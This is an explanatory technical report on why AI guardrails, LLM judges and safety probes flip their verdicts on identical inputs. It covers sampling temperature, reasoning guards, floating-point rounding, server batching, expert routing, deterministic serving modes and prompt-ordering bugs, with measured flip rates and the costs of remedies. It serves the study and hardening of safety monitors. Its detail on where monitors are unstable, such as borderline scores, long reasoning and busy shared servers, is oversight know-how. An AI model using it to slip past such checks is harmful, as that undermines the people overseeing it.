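### Guards that write before they decide

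In the score-plus-noise model, a small disturbance produces a small change in the score. This can fail when a guard writes out its reasoning, because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. If noise changed 0.19% of tokens, as in the small language model, and the changes were independent, a 200-token explanation would have about a 32% chance of at least one change. Many would make no difference, but one could lead to a different argument and a very different final score.

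*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) shows both outcomes with a small language model that answered 3,380 maths, knowledge and coding questions at temperature 0. Restarting the same software changed the text of about 25% of the answers but changed whether they were right in only 1.4% of cases. On one maths problem, Rane switched on a feature that should only speed up processing. The first 46% of the answer stayed the same, then one extra word appeared in a sentence restating the problem. The reasoning that followed led to 13 instead of the correct answer, 26.

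Close token choices still matter in long answers, but each long answer contains many of them. Rane ranked the answers by the margins of the model's closest token choices. The 10% with the narrowest margins accounted for 70% of the changes between right and wrong. Answer length predicted these changes almost as well, since a long answer has more places where a token can change. With features that should not affect the output, 4.5 to 6.5% of long maths derivations changed between right and wrong, compared with less than 0.5% of answers to the general-knowledge questions.

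For a reasoning guard, a confident score on one run is therefore weaker evidence of a stable verdict. The guard could give the same text 0.1 after one argument and 0.9 after another, both far from the threshold. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* reports that reasoning guards' scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1. Few texts then score near 0.5, but a text's verdict can still change if its score jumps from near 0 to near 1, or the reverse, between runs.

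Such jumps seem to be uncommon in safety filtering. The same study examined a reasoning guard's internal state at early, middle and late points in its reasoning, and found that it indicated the same verdict at all three. Resampling the reasoning changed the majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs, which fits the 2.5% flip rate in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*. A guard's verdict therefore seems less sensitive to the exact wording of its reasoning than the answer to a long maths problem is. Both experiments sampled the reasoning at random, so their rates of change include the effect of random token choice as well as any numerical noise.

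## Random sampling in guardrails that generate text

The disturbances in the previous section were mostly small changes in the numbers a model computes. Random token choice can change a verdict even when those numbers are identical on every run. It affects any guardrail that writes its verdict as text at a temperature above 0, including LLM judges, guard models that write a label, and guards that reason first.

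### How temperature changes the block probability

Suppose a guard can answer only "unsafe" or "safe", and let Δ be the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe". The software divides the logits by the temperature, T, before turning them into probabilities. The guard therefore writes "unsafe", and blocks the text, with probability

q = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)).

With Δ = 1, the model favors "unsafe" by the same amount on every run. How often the verdict follows that preference depends on T:

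| Temperature | Block probability | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.01% |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the label with the higher logit, and this guard always blocks.

The flip rate depends only on the ratio of Δ to T, so a larger gap offsets a higher temperature. To keep a text's flip rate below 1%, the gap must be at least 5.3 times the temperature. At T = 1, the model must give one label a probability of about 99.5%. At T = 0.3, a gap of 1.6 is enough, which corresponds to a probability of 83% before the temperature is applied.

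Over many texts, the flip rate depends on how many have small gaps. If the gaps are spread roughly evenly on both sides of zero, adding up 2q(1−q) over all of them gives

overall flip rate ≈ 2 × T × density of gaps at zero.

If 5% of texts have gaps between −0.5 and 0.5, the density is 0.05, and the overall flip rate is about 10% at T = 1 and 3% at T = 0.3. About 90% of the flips come from texts whose gap is within 3T of zero. At T = 1 this range covers scores from about 0.05 to 0.95, so sampling can flip the verdict even when a text's score is far from a threshold of 0.5. In the earlier example of small numerical noise, almost all the flips came from texts with scores within 0.02 of the threshold.

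### Reading the probability instead of sampling the label

An operator who can see the label's probability can compare it with a fixed threshold instead of sampling. If the probability of "unsafe" is 0.73 and the threshold is 0.70, the guardrail blocks on every run. With sampling, the software in effect draws a random number between 0 and 1 on each run and blocks if the number is below 0.73. This is equivalent to picking a new random threshold each time.

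Sampling also makes the verdicts less accurate. Suppose 73% of the texts with this score are harmful. A guardrail that blocks every text with this score is wrong 27% of the time. A guardrail that samples its verdicts allows 27% of the harmful texts and blocks 73% of the harmless ones, so it is wrong about 39% of the time (0.73 × 0.27 + 0.27 × 0.73).

Fixing the seed can make sampled verdicts repeatable, but only if other conditions also stay fixed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a sampled output is reproducible if the model's weights, its full input, the sampling settings, the state of the random-number generator and the numerical environment all stay the same. Customers of a hosted service control only some of these.

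A fixed seed can also set a threshold that nobody chose. If every request starts from the same seed and the label is the first token, the verdicts repeat because the guard uses the same random number for every text. If that number is 0.9, the guard blocks only texts with a score above 0.9.

Some LLM judges write a numerical score, and sampling makes that score vary between runs on the same input. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) measured this variation for a judge that rated how sycophantic, or flattering, a model's replies were. The judge scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a reply's five scores was 0.07 points at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0.

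The judge still ranked the replies about equally well at all three temperatures, with a correlation of about 0.88 between its scores and the intended level of sycophancy. However, that correlation uses the average of each reply's five scores, and the replies came from three widely separated levels. A guardrail that compares a single score with a threshold does not average out the variation between scores.

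### Judges at the default temperature

If the operator of an LLM judge doesn't set its temperature, the judge runs at a default one. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) found this problem in aisev, an open-source tool from the Japan AI Safety Institute for testing AI safety. The tool uses an LLM judge to decide whether each answer passes or fails, but its code sets neither a temperature nor a seed, so the model provider applied its default temperature of 1.0 without warning. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on individual items reached about 50%, meaning that pass and fail were about equally common on the least consistent items.

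Tamba then made 690 calls to models from two providers, using several sampling settings. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced verdict changes but did not eliminate them. Even when the judge was limited to its most probable token at each step, the verdict varied on 1 or 2 of 7 items, because rounding errors can change which token is most probable.

Seven items are very few, and all were borderline. The study shows that a real safety-testing tool can return an arbitrary pass or fail on such cases, but not how often this happens on ordinary ones. Neither the 50% nor the 1 or 2 in 7 is therefore a general flip rate.

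*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) offers a rough comparison from outside safety. It tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on choosing the better of two answers for 29 tasks. Each model made every comparison 50 times at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict on that task.

Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of verdicts that go against the majority, not the share of pairs of runs that disagree. Leaving ties aside, an average flip rate of 13.6% means that between 14 and 24% of pairs disagree, depending on how the minority verdicts are spread across tasks. They were spread very unevenly. Each judge gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on about a third of the 29 tasks, but on 8 tasks more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority.

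These rates are higher than the 4.8 to 8.6% that Li and colleagues measured for LLM judges on moderation, but the comparisons were unusually close. When the judges scored the two sets of answers separately, both sets averaged above 9 out of 10. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the inputs were not strictly identical. GPT-4o-mini favored the answer shown first on 21 of the 29 tasks, so some of the changes probably came from the shuffling rather than from random token choice.

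### Refusals by chat models

Sampling also affects chat models' own refusals. *The Instability of Safety* tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two public test sets. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. An LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed at least once across the five seeds:

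| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

These are any-change rates over five runs, so they are higher than the corresponding flip rates. If four runs agree and one differs, 4 of the 10 possible pairs of runs disagree, and a three-to-two split raises that to 6. The study also reports how many replies matched the most common label for their request, which we can use to estimate how often each split occurred. The resulting average flip rate is roughly 4% at temperature 0 and 10% at temperature 1.

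Lowering the temperature helped less than the formula for a single label predicts. If the effect of sampling were proportional to T, a temperature of 0.3 would produce 30% of the increase seen at 1.0, but by the same estimate it produced about half. This is likely because a reply involves many random choices rather than one choice between two labels, and a different word near the start can turn a refusal into an answer.

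The changes were concentrated in requests to reproduce copyrighted text. In the study, a request counts as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies across all temperatures have the same label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. One copyright request led to 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. If these figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, as the surrounding analysis suggests, copyright accounts for about 100 of that model's roughly 125 unstable requests. The categories are approximate because they come from matching keywords after the experiment.

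The overall rates therefore depend heavily on how many copyright requests the test set contains. A developer whose users mostly ask about other subjects could see much lower rates. Using three labels instead of just refusal and compliance also makes the results look less stable. Over all 20 runs, the average any-change rate was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when partial compliance counted as full compliance, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

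Some of the changes came from the judge rather than the models. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1.0, as aisev's judge did. The study measured this effect on requests for which a model wrote exactly the same reply five times at temperature 0. The judge labeled these identical replies inconsistently for 1 of 643 requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5.

Across all temperatures, the judge gave different verdicts to identical Qwen 2.5 replies in 3.6% of pairs. Qwen 2.5 had a flip rate of about 4.6% at temperature 0, by the estimate used above, so the judge's inconsistency could explain much of that rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave different verdicts in only 0.4% of pairs of identical replies. The large rise in that model's flip rate between temperatures 0 and 1 is therefore better evidence that sampling changes refusals.

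Sampling in a chat model can also change what users experience, even when the guardrail itself is stable. If a user sends the same request again, the main model may write a different reply, and the output guard then judges a different text. Hydari and Iqbal describe a similar effect in AI agents, where one different token can lead to a different tool call. To test whether the guard is unstable, an operator has to save the reply or tool call and submit it to the guard again unchanged.

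### Guards that reason before deciding

A guard that reasons first makes many random choices before it reaches its verdict. The reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a model with 3 billion parameters that checks text and images, wrote about 238 tokens per verdict. The block probability of such a guard is an average over all the explanations it might write:

q = Σ P(explanation) × P(block, given that explanation).

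The experimenters measured the effect of these choices by having the guard write its reasoning five times for each input, at a moderate temperature. The flip rate was 2.5% on text, as quoted earlier, and 7.8% on images. This difference fits the pattern that changes cluster among close calls, because the guard's internal state separated harmful from harmless inputs less clearly for images than for text. A simple classifier using that state ranked a harmful input above a harmless one 91% of the time for text and 75% of the time for images.

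After this guard had written its reasoning, the probability of the verdict token was essentially 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. Nearly all of the instability therefore comes from the reasoning rather than from the random choice of that token.

Reading the label's probability doesn't remove the randomness from a reasoning guard, because that probability reflects only the one explanation the guard generated. To estimate q, the operator would have to generate several explanations and count the verdicts. The study's own guard, ResponseGuard, avoids the problem by computing a probability of harm in a single pass without generating text, so it involves no random sampling.

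Both flip rates come from running one small guard on public test sets. They could be higher at temperature 1 or with a policy that takes several steps of reasoning to apply.

### Temperature settings that providers have withdrawn

Setting the temperature to 0 can reduce these changes, but several leading models no longer allow it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting, the top-p setting (which limits sampling to the most probable tokens) and any request for token probabilities whenever a model is reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run with reasoning turned off, so operators can neither set their temperature nor read the probability of a label. The restriction doesn't apply to GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when their reasoning is turned off. The guide does not mention seeds.

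Anthropic has made a similar change. Requests to Claude Opus 5 return an error if they set a temperature other than the default, as requests to Opus 4.7 and 4.8 already did. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests that set a temperature can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, which launched in October 2026 and which Anthropic recommends for high-volume work. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other temperatures. Reasoning is always on in Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so operators who use either as a judge can't request a verdict without it.

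OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 without returning an error. An operator could set the temperature to 0, see the request succeed and wrongly conclude that sampling was off. Repeating some borderline requests is a better check than reading the configuration file.

Operators have also lost some ways to make a model answer with a label immediately. One was prefilling, in which the operator writes the start of the model's reply so that the label comes next. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists prefilling as unsupported on both models, and developers can no longer force the model to use a particular tool. They can still require the fields of a tool call to follow a strict format, which should prevent some parsing failures but doesn't determine whether the model writes "safe"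 or "unsafe" in the field.

The main remaining setting on these models is effort, which controls how much the model reasons. At lower effort, the model usually reasons less and so makes fewer random choices, but none of the experiments described here tested whether lower effort makes verdicts more consistent.

The operator still controls the prompt, the thresholds in their own code and the number of verdicts collected for each input, so they can take a majority vote. They can also choose a model that still accepts a temperature. If they run an open guard model on their own hardware, they have full control over the temperature and seed and can read the label's probability.

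## Rounding errors and batching

The same guardrail model can change its verdict on the same input even without random sampling. The judge in Tamba's tests still varied on one or two of seven borderline items at temperature 0. A classifier that writes no text can also return slightly different probabilities for the same input. These differences arise because the computer can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes how it rounds them.

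### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store the numbers inside a model in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers.

Suppose a program adds 256 + 1 + 1, rounding after every step, in a number format that can store 256 and 258 but not 257. If it adds from left to right, the first sum is 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258 and rounds to 256 under the standard rule for ties. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is exactly 258.

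A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU). Many kernels keep the running total in float32, which has 24 significant binary digits, and round to bfloat16 only when they store the result. Both orders then give 258. But the order can still change the last digits of a float32 total, and the final rounding can magnify that difference. For example, 256.99997 and 257.00003 differ by less than one part in a million, but they round to 256 and 258 in bfloat16.

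Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, shows that the order of addition can change the result of even a short sum. In its example, a program adds four numbers between 0.0000000001 and 1, together with their negatives, in 10,000 random orders. The true total is always zero, but the program returned 102 different results, all tiny. A language model adds thousands of products for each number it computes, across dozens of layers.

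### From server load to verdict

Rounding causes instability only when runs add the numbers in different orders. On a shared server, the order depends on how many requests the server is processing.

A GPU has many cores that work in parallel. When a batch is large, all the cores stay busy even if each one computes whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each long sum across several cores and then adds the partial totals. This is faster, but it groups the numbers differently. For small batches, the software may also use a different hardware instruction, which can add the numbers in a different order.

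A guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" at temperature 0 can give different verdicts on the same request depending on how many other requests the server processes with it. For example, the server might split its sums into parts when it processes the request alone at night, but not when it batches the request with 31 others at noon. Rounding then makes the results differ in their last digits. These differences pass through the layers and slightly change the final logits, which can change the verdict if the two labels are almost tied.

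Batching is one source of the noise in the score-plus-noise model. The noise can be coarse if the system stores logits in bfloat16, because bfloat16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Two labels can then have exactly equal logits, and raising the "unsafe" logit by one step moves its probability from 0.50 to 0.53.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that when a language model answers a request, its rounding errors don't depend on the order in which the GPU's parallel cores finish. This contradicts a common explanation, which is that cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results to a shared total as they finish, so the rounding varies at random. Multiplying the same two bfloat16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time, although many cores work on it at once. Some kernels do add results in order of arrival, but a language model doesn't normally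 need them to produce text. There is usually enough work to give each core its own sums, and when the software does split a sum, it can combine the parts in a fixed order.

If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers. A user who resends the same input can still get a different answer because the other users' requests in the batch have changed. The same problem arises on ordinary processors and on Google's TPU chips.

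One passage the post disputes is from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, in which Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads. They changed the batch size and hardware deliberately, so their measurements don't depend on that explanation. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) agree with Thinking Machines Lab that the kernels a language model uses to generate text do not add results in order of arrival.

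Thinking Machines Lab also tested its explanation by removing the suspected cause. It first sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 distinct completions, with the most common appearing 78 times. When the team switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

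The completions in the first run all began with the same 102 tokens. They split at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". If that token had been a guardrail's verdict, the flip rate would have been 2 × 0.992 × 0.008, or about 1.6%. One prompt isn't enough to estimate a general rate, but the late split fits the earlier finding that long outputs have more chances to diverge.

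For the same reason, Llama Guard 3's phishing verdicts, which were consistent on the researchers' own hardware, may vary on a busy shared server. When requests are sent one at a time to an otherwise idle machine, the batch size is always one, so the software splits their sums the same way each time.

### Precision, batch size and hardware

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the number format matters. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on maths and coding problems. Each model ran in 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32).

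On a standard maths test, one reasoning model's answers differed between at least two of the 12 setups on more than 90% of the problems in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32. On a harder set of 30 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy across the setups was about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in float32. For the two models that did not reason at length, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was below 2 points.

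In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model's answers diverged at one word between two setups. In the first, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In the second, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have". Each probability moved by about three percentage points. A guardrail score that moved this much could cross a threshold of 0.5 from 0.47 or 0.53. Yuan and colleagues chose this example because the answers diverged, so typical movements are smaller.

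The variation also depended on the hardware. It tended to be larger with four GPUs than with two, probably because the GPUs split the sums between them and then combine the partial totals. It was slightly larger on one type of GPU than on the other. A provider that spreads identical requests over different machines could therefore add to the instability, even if each machine is consistent.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities vary between runs. They ran exam questions 50 times in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16, filling the rest of each batch with other questions, and compared runs only up to the first token that differed. The probabilities of most candidate tokens hardly changed. Only those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, although the logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities.

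This happens because, as noted earlier, the same change in the logits moves a middling probability much further than one near 0 or 1. The noise was similar in size on four kinds of processor and in models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. A larger guard model is therefore not necessarily less noisy, though its verdicts could still be steadier if it gave fewer texts a middling score.

Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. They compared different things, since Fu and colleagues varied the other requests in the batch and Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware at each batch size. An operator can't assume from either result that small batches are safer. A verdict is repeatable when the batch affects the arithmetic in the same way every time.

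### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models use a mixture of experts, a design in which some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which of them processes the token, and the layer's output may then change a lot instead of slightly.

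*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) includes routing among the causes of varying output, and notes that it can depend on server load as well as on tiny numerical differences. Load can affect routing directly in designs that limit how many tokens an expert accepts from one batch, because other users' tokens may fill an expert before a given token reaches it.

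Two studies added random noise to each token's vector (the list of numbers that represents it) to test how easily a router's choice of experts changes. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) concludes that standard routing is sensitive to small, meaningless noise. In *Variational Routing* (2026), the choice of experts became much less stable once the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5% of the vectors' average magnitude.

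That noise may be far larger than rounding noise, even though the figure looks similar. If the experimenters added noise of that size to each number in the vector separately, as is usual, the total for a vector of 2,000 numbers would be about 22% of the vector's length. These tests therefore show that routers can be fragile, but not how often rounding alone changes their choices.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature 0 under three levels of real server load. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the text changed with load on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. Expert routing could explain the difference, but so could other differences between the models.

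But routing does not have to be random. The model in the Feynman test is also a mixture of experts, and its completions all matched once the order of addition was fixed.

### How often a probe's verdict changes

The closest evidence on filters comes from probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested whether probes' verdicts change when a server uses a different batch size or number format. The study covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in float32, bfloat16 and float16 (a 16-bit format that keeps 11 significant binary digits).

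Each model read short texts and then wrote 20 tokens at temperature 0. Khatri recorded the activations at four depths and four positions: the end of the prompt and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. Khatri then trained three types of probe on these activations, from a simple linear classifier to a small neural network. Khatri discarded the probes for Gemma in float16 because the activations were too large for the format, which left 768 probes.

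The probes tested whether a film review was positive or a text message was spam. None tested for safety. Khatri counted changed verdicts by running the same probe on the activations from two runs of the same text.

At the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, counting changes of batch size and of format together. This table shows the results when only the batch size changed:

| Format | End of prompt | 20th token, all texts | 20th token, same generated text | 20th token, diverged text |
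|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | none diverged |
| float16 | 0.018% | 0.63% | 0.04% | 15.8% |
| bfloat16 | 0.14% | 3.6% | 0.28% | 13.2% |

For an operator who serves a model in bfloat16, the relevant figure at the prompt is 0.14%, or about one verdict in 700.

The float32 zeros cover 201,960 evaluations over the four positions, but these come from only 1,870 texts, which several probes classified many times, so they are weaker evidence than the total suggests. There is also a reason to expect the result at the prompt, since changing the batch size for Llama and Qwen left almost all the float32 activations there identical to the last digit. Khatri warns that this may not hold on another GPU or with other kernels.

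In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the model's first generated token for 2.1% of texts, about 15 times as often as it changed the probes' verdicts at the prompt. A probe separates two fairly distinct classes, while the model selects from roughly 100,000 tokens, and the top two often have close scores. By the 20th token, the two runs were producing different tokens for 25% of texts.

Most changes in the probes' later verdicts came from these differences in the text. Across all comparisons, 12.9% of verdicts at the 20th token changed when the generated text had diverged, compared with 0.15% when it had not. In bfloat16, with only the batch size varying, about a quarter of the texts had diverged, and these accounted for roughly 94% of the changed verdicts.

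The changes went in both directions almost equally often, so they mostly cancelled out in the probes' overall accuracy. Such a filter would start wrongly flagging some harmless texts about as often as it stopped flagging others.

A safety probe would probably change its verdict more often than 0.14% of the time. Sentiment and spam are fairly easy to classify, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because their texts are harder to classify and more scores fall near the threshold. The batches were also small for a commercial service, and none of the models was a mixture of experts.

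### Fixed inputs and generated text

Khatri's results suggest that rounding affects filters that read a fixed input differently from filters that read generated text. A classifier that checks a user's request receives the same text each time, so rounding can change its verdict only in borderline cases.

An output guard checks the main model's reply, and rounding, like sampling, can change that reply between runs of the same request. If one reply contains a dangerous detail that another leaves out, blocking only the first is correct. The user still sees the same request pass once and fail once, but making the guard more consistent would not solve the problem.

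In Khatri's experiment, the probes were about as accurate on diverged text as on matching text, so the changes do not mean the probes handled the new text badly. Later tokens were also harder to judge. On texts that had not diverged, accuracy fell from 94.6% at the prompt to 87.7% at the 20th token, which suggests more scores were near the threshold. For monitors that read generated text, Khatri recommends making generation repeatable, processing the finished text again under fixed conditions, or measuring the monitor's own flip rate.

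A guard that reasons before deciding belongs partly in both groups. The text it checks may be fixed, but its verdict depends on reasoning it generates, and rounding can change that reasoning. Rounding at temperature 0 should change the reasoning less often than random sampling does, so it would probably cause fewer flips than the 2.5% that sampling caused in the reasoning guard described earlier.

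### Making the numbers independent of the batch

The direct remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab published a set for the three kinds of operation in a language model that involve long sums:

- For normalisation, which rescales a token's numbers, one core always adds up the whole sum, even if other cores are idle.
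- For matrix multiplication, the software uses one fixed method for every batch size instead of picking the fastest.
- For attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, the software splits the tokens into pieces of a fixed size. It would divide 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, for example, where ordinary software might use four pieces of 250 on one occasion and two of 500 on another.

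All three lose some speed because they prevent the software from adapting to the batch. SGLang, an open-source system for running language models, built a deterministic mode on these kernels. LMSYS announced the mode in September 2025 in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, which describes repeat tests of 50 trials each. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs per test, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, which makes sampling at temperatures above 0 repeatable.

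Deterministic mode slows down every request on the server, including those that do not need it. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Switching to deterministic mode cut the server's output from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

Their own system, LLM-42, avoids this by checking and repairing the output afterwards. It generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then processes a block of them again in a fixed-size batch and compares the results. If the tokens match, it releases them to the user. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, and continues from there. It also overwrites the intermediate numbers stored during the fast pass, so that their rounding errors can't affect later tokens.

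Only requests that ask for a repeatable answer go through this check. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. Mismatches were uncommon. When every request needed checking, the system regenerated about 11% of tokens in the worst of eight workloads.

LLM-42's check works because most ordinary kernels give a request the same result if the total batch size stays the same, whatever the other requests contain. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) use this property more directly by keeping the batch at a repeatable shape. CoRun pads the batch with filler when there are too few requests.

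Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own, but the serving system picks a different kernel, or different settings for the same kernel, as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, finds the few values through which the batch influences that choice and fixes them in advance.

A more precise number format is a partial alternative. Float32 greatly reduces rounding errors, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles both memory use and running time. They propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in bfloat16 and converts them to float32 for each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full float32, though up to 3.4% of outputs still diverged.

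These are the measured costs, each compared with normal operation on the same system:

| Method | Cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, first release | 62% more time | Thinking Machines Lab |
| SGLang deterministic mode, 2025 | 34% more time on average | LMSYS |
| SGLang deterministic mode, January 2026 | 24–36% less output per second | Gond and colleagues |
| SGLang deterministic mode, November 2026 | 1.6–6.3 times the delay per token | Xin and colleagues |
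| vLLM batch-invariant mode, November 2026 | 2.8–10.3 times the delay per token | Xin and colleagues |
| LLM-42, 1 request in 11 checked | 2% less output per second | Gond and colleagues |
| Fixed batch shape | 5.4–6.9% more delay | *BlockLock* |
| Detent | 1.04–1.17 times the delay per token | Xin and colleagues |

The large multiples for SGLang and vLLM, another open-source serving system, are partly due to overload. Xin and colleagues sent requests at rates that the normal mode could handle, but at the highest rates the slower deterministic modes fell behind and requests queued. When the team limited each system to a load it could sustain, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long per token as Detent in the two cases reported.

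LLM-42's overhead also depends on the workload. Xin and colleagues adapted it to a newer version of SGLang and compared it with Detent on a smaller model. LLM-42's median response time was 15 to 20% longer than Detent's when 2% of requests needed checking, and about four to five times as long when all of them did. A guardrail operator would probably want every verdict to be repeatable, so the second case is more relevant to a guard that writes out its reasoning.

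All these tests involved generating text, often hundreds of tokens per request. A guard that reads the probability of one label needs only to process the prompt. LLM-42 makes that step repeatable by controlling how it batches prompts, so it doesn't need to check the result afterwards. None of these studies measured the slowdown for such a guard, which could be quite different.

### What serving systems support now

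vLLM and SGLang now each offer a mode intended to make results independent of the batch, but these modes work better for some models than others. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 on one GPU, comparing every next-token logit down to the last digit while varying how the server processed the same text.

On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode produced matching results in every comparison. SGLang's deterministic mode did too with one of its two attention methods, but with the other it failed some tests that did not involve the batch. On Gemma3-4B, all four combinations of system and attention method produced mismatches. When only the batch varied, between 193 and 256 of 296 comparisons matched. One cause was that the software chose how to compute attention based on the longest text in the batch, so another user's long request could change the result.

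The tests also covered other ways a busy server changes its calculations. It may process a long prompt in pieces whose sizes depend on the load, and it may reuse stored results when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. Reuse matters for guardrails because they often put the same long template before every text they check. In vLLM's normal mode on Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt processed from scratch matched one that reused stored results in only 3 of 14 comparisons. A guard's score could therefore differ slightly depending on whether the server still had its template in memory.

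Most differences in the last digits do not affect the verdict, so these mismatches do not show how often it would change. They are still a reason for operators to test the mode with the guard model they use instead of relying on the setting's name. Qin and colleagues built their own system, Vosti, with a formal proof that such choices cannot affect the result, subject to assumptions about the compiler and the GPU. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode but generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

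SGLang's deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models when it launched, but Xin and colleagues later found that both systems' modes were batch-invariant on one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

These modes are available only to people who run the model themselves or whose provider has switched them on. A customer who sends text to a hosted guardrail cannot control the batch or the kernels. Even with a mode on, results are repeatable only within one setup. Moving to another type of GPU, changing the number of GPUs or updating the software can change the rounding again, and with it the verdict on text close to the threshold.

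## Ordering, timeouts and other causes outside the model

A guardrail can give different verdicts on the same request even if its model is repeatable. The surrounding code assembles the model's input and turns the model's answer into an action, and either step can produce a different result when a user resends the request. Temperature 0 and batch-invariant kernels don't prevent this, because they only help the model give the same answer to the same input.

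### How an unordered set changes the prompt

A set is a data structure that holds items without duplicates and in no particular order. Suppose a developer stores three harm categories (fraud, self-harm and violence) in a Python set, and the code joins them into the guard's prompt. One server may send the model this instruction:

- Block the text if it involves violence, fraud, self-harm.

Another server running the same code may send this one:

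- Block the text if it involves self-harm, violence, fraud.

The user's text is identical, but the model receives two different inputs.

The order varies because Python decides where to store each string in a set using a number computed from the string, called a hash. According to a copy of Python's documentation hosted by Nexedi, Python mixes a random value into these hashes. The value stays the same while a program runs but changes each time it starts. Python's developers introduced this because attackers could overload web servers by sending strings with matching hashes, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software.

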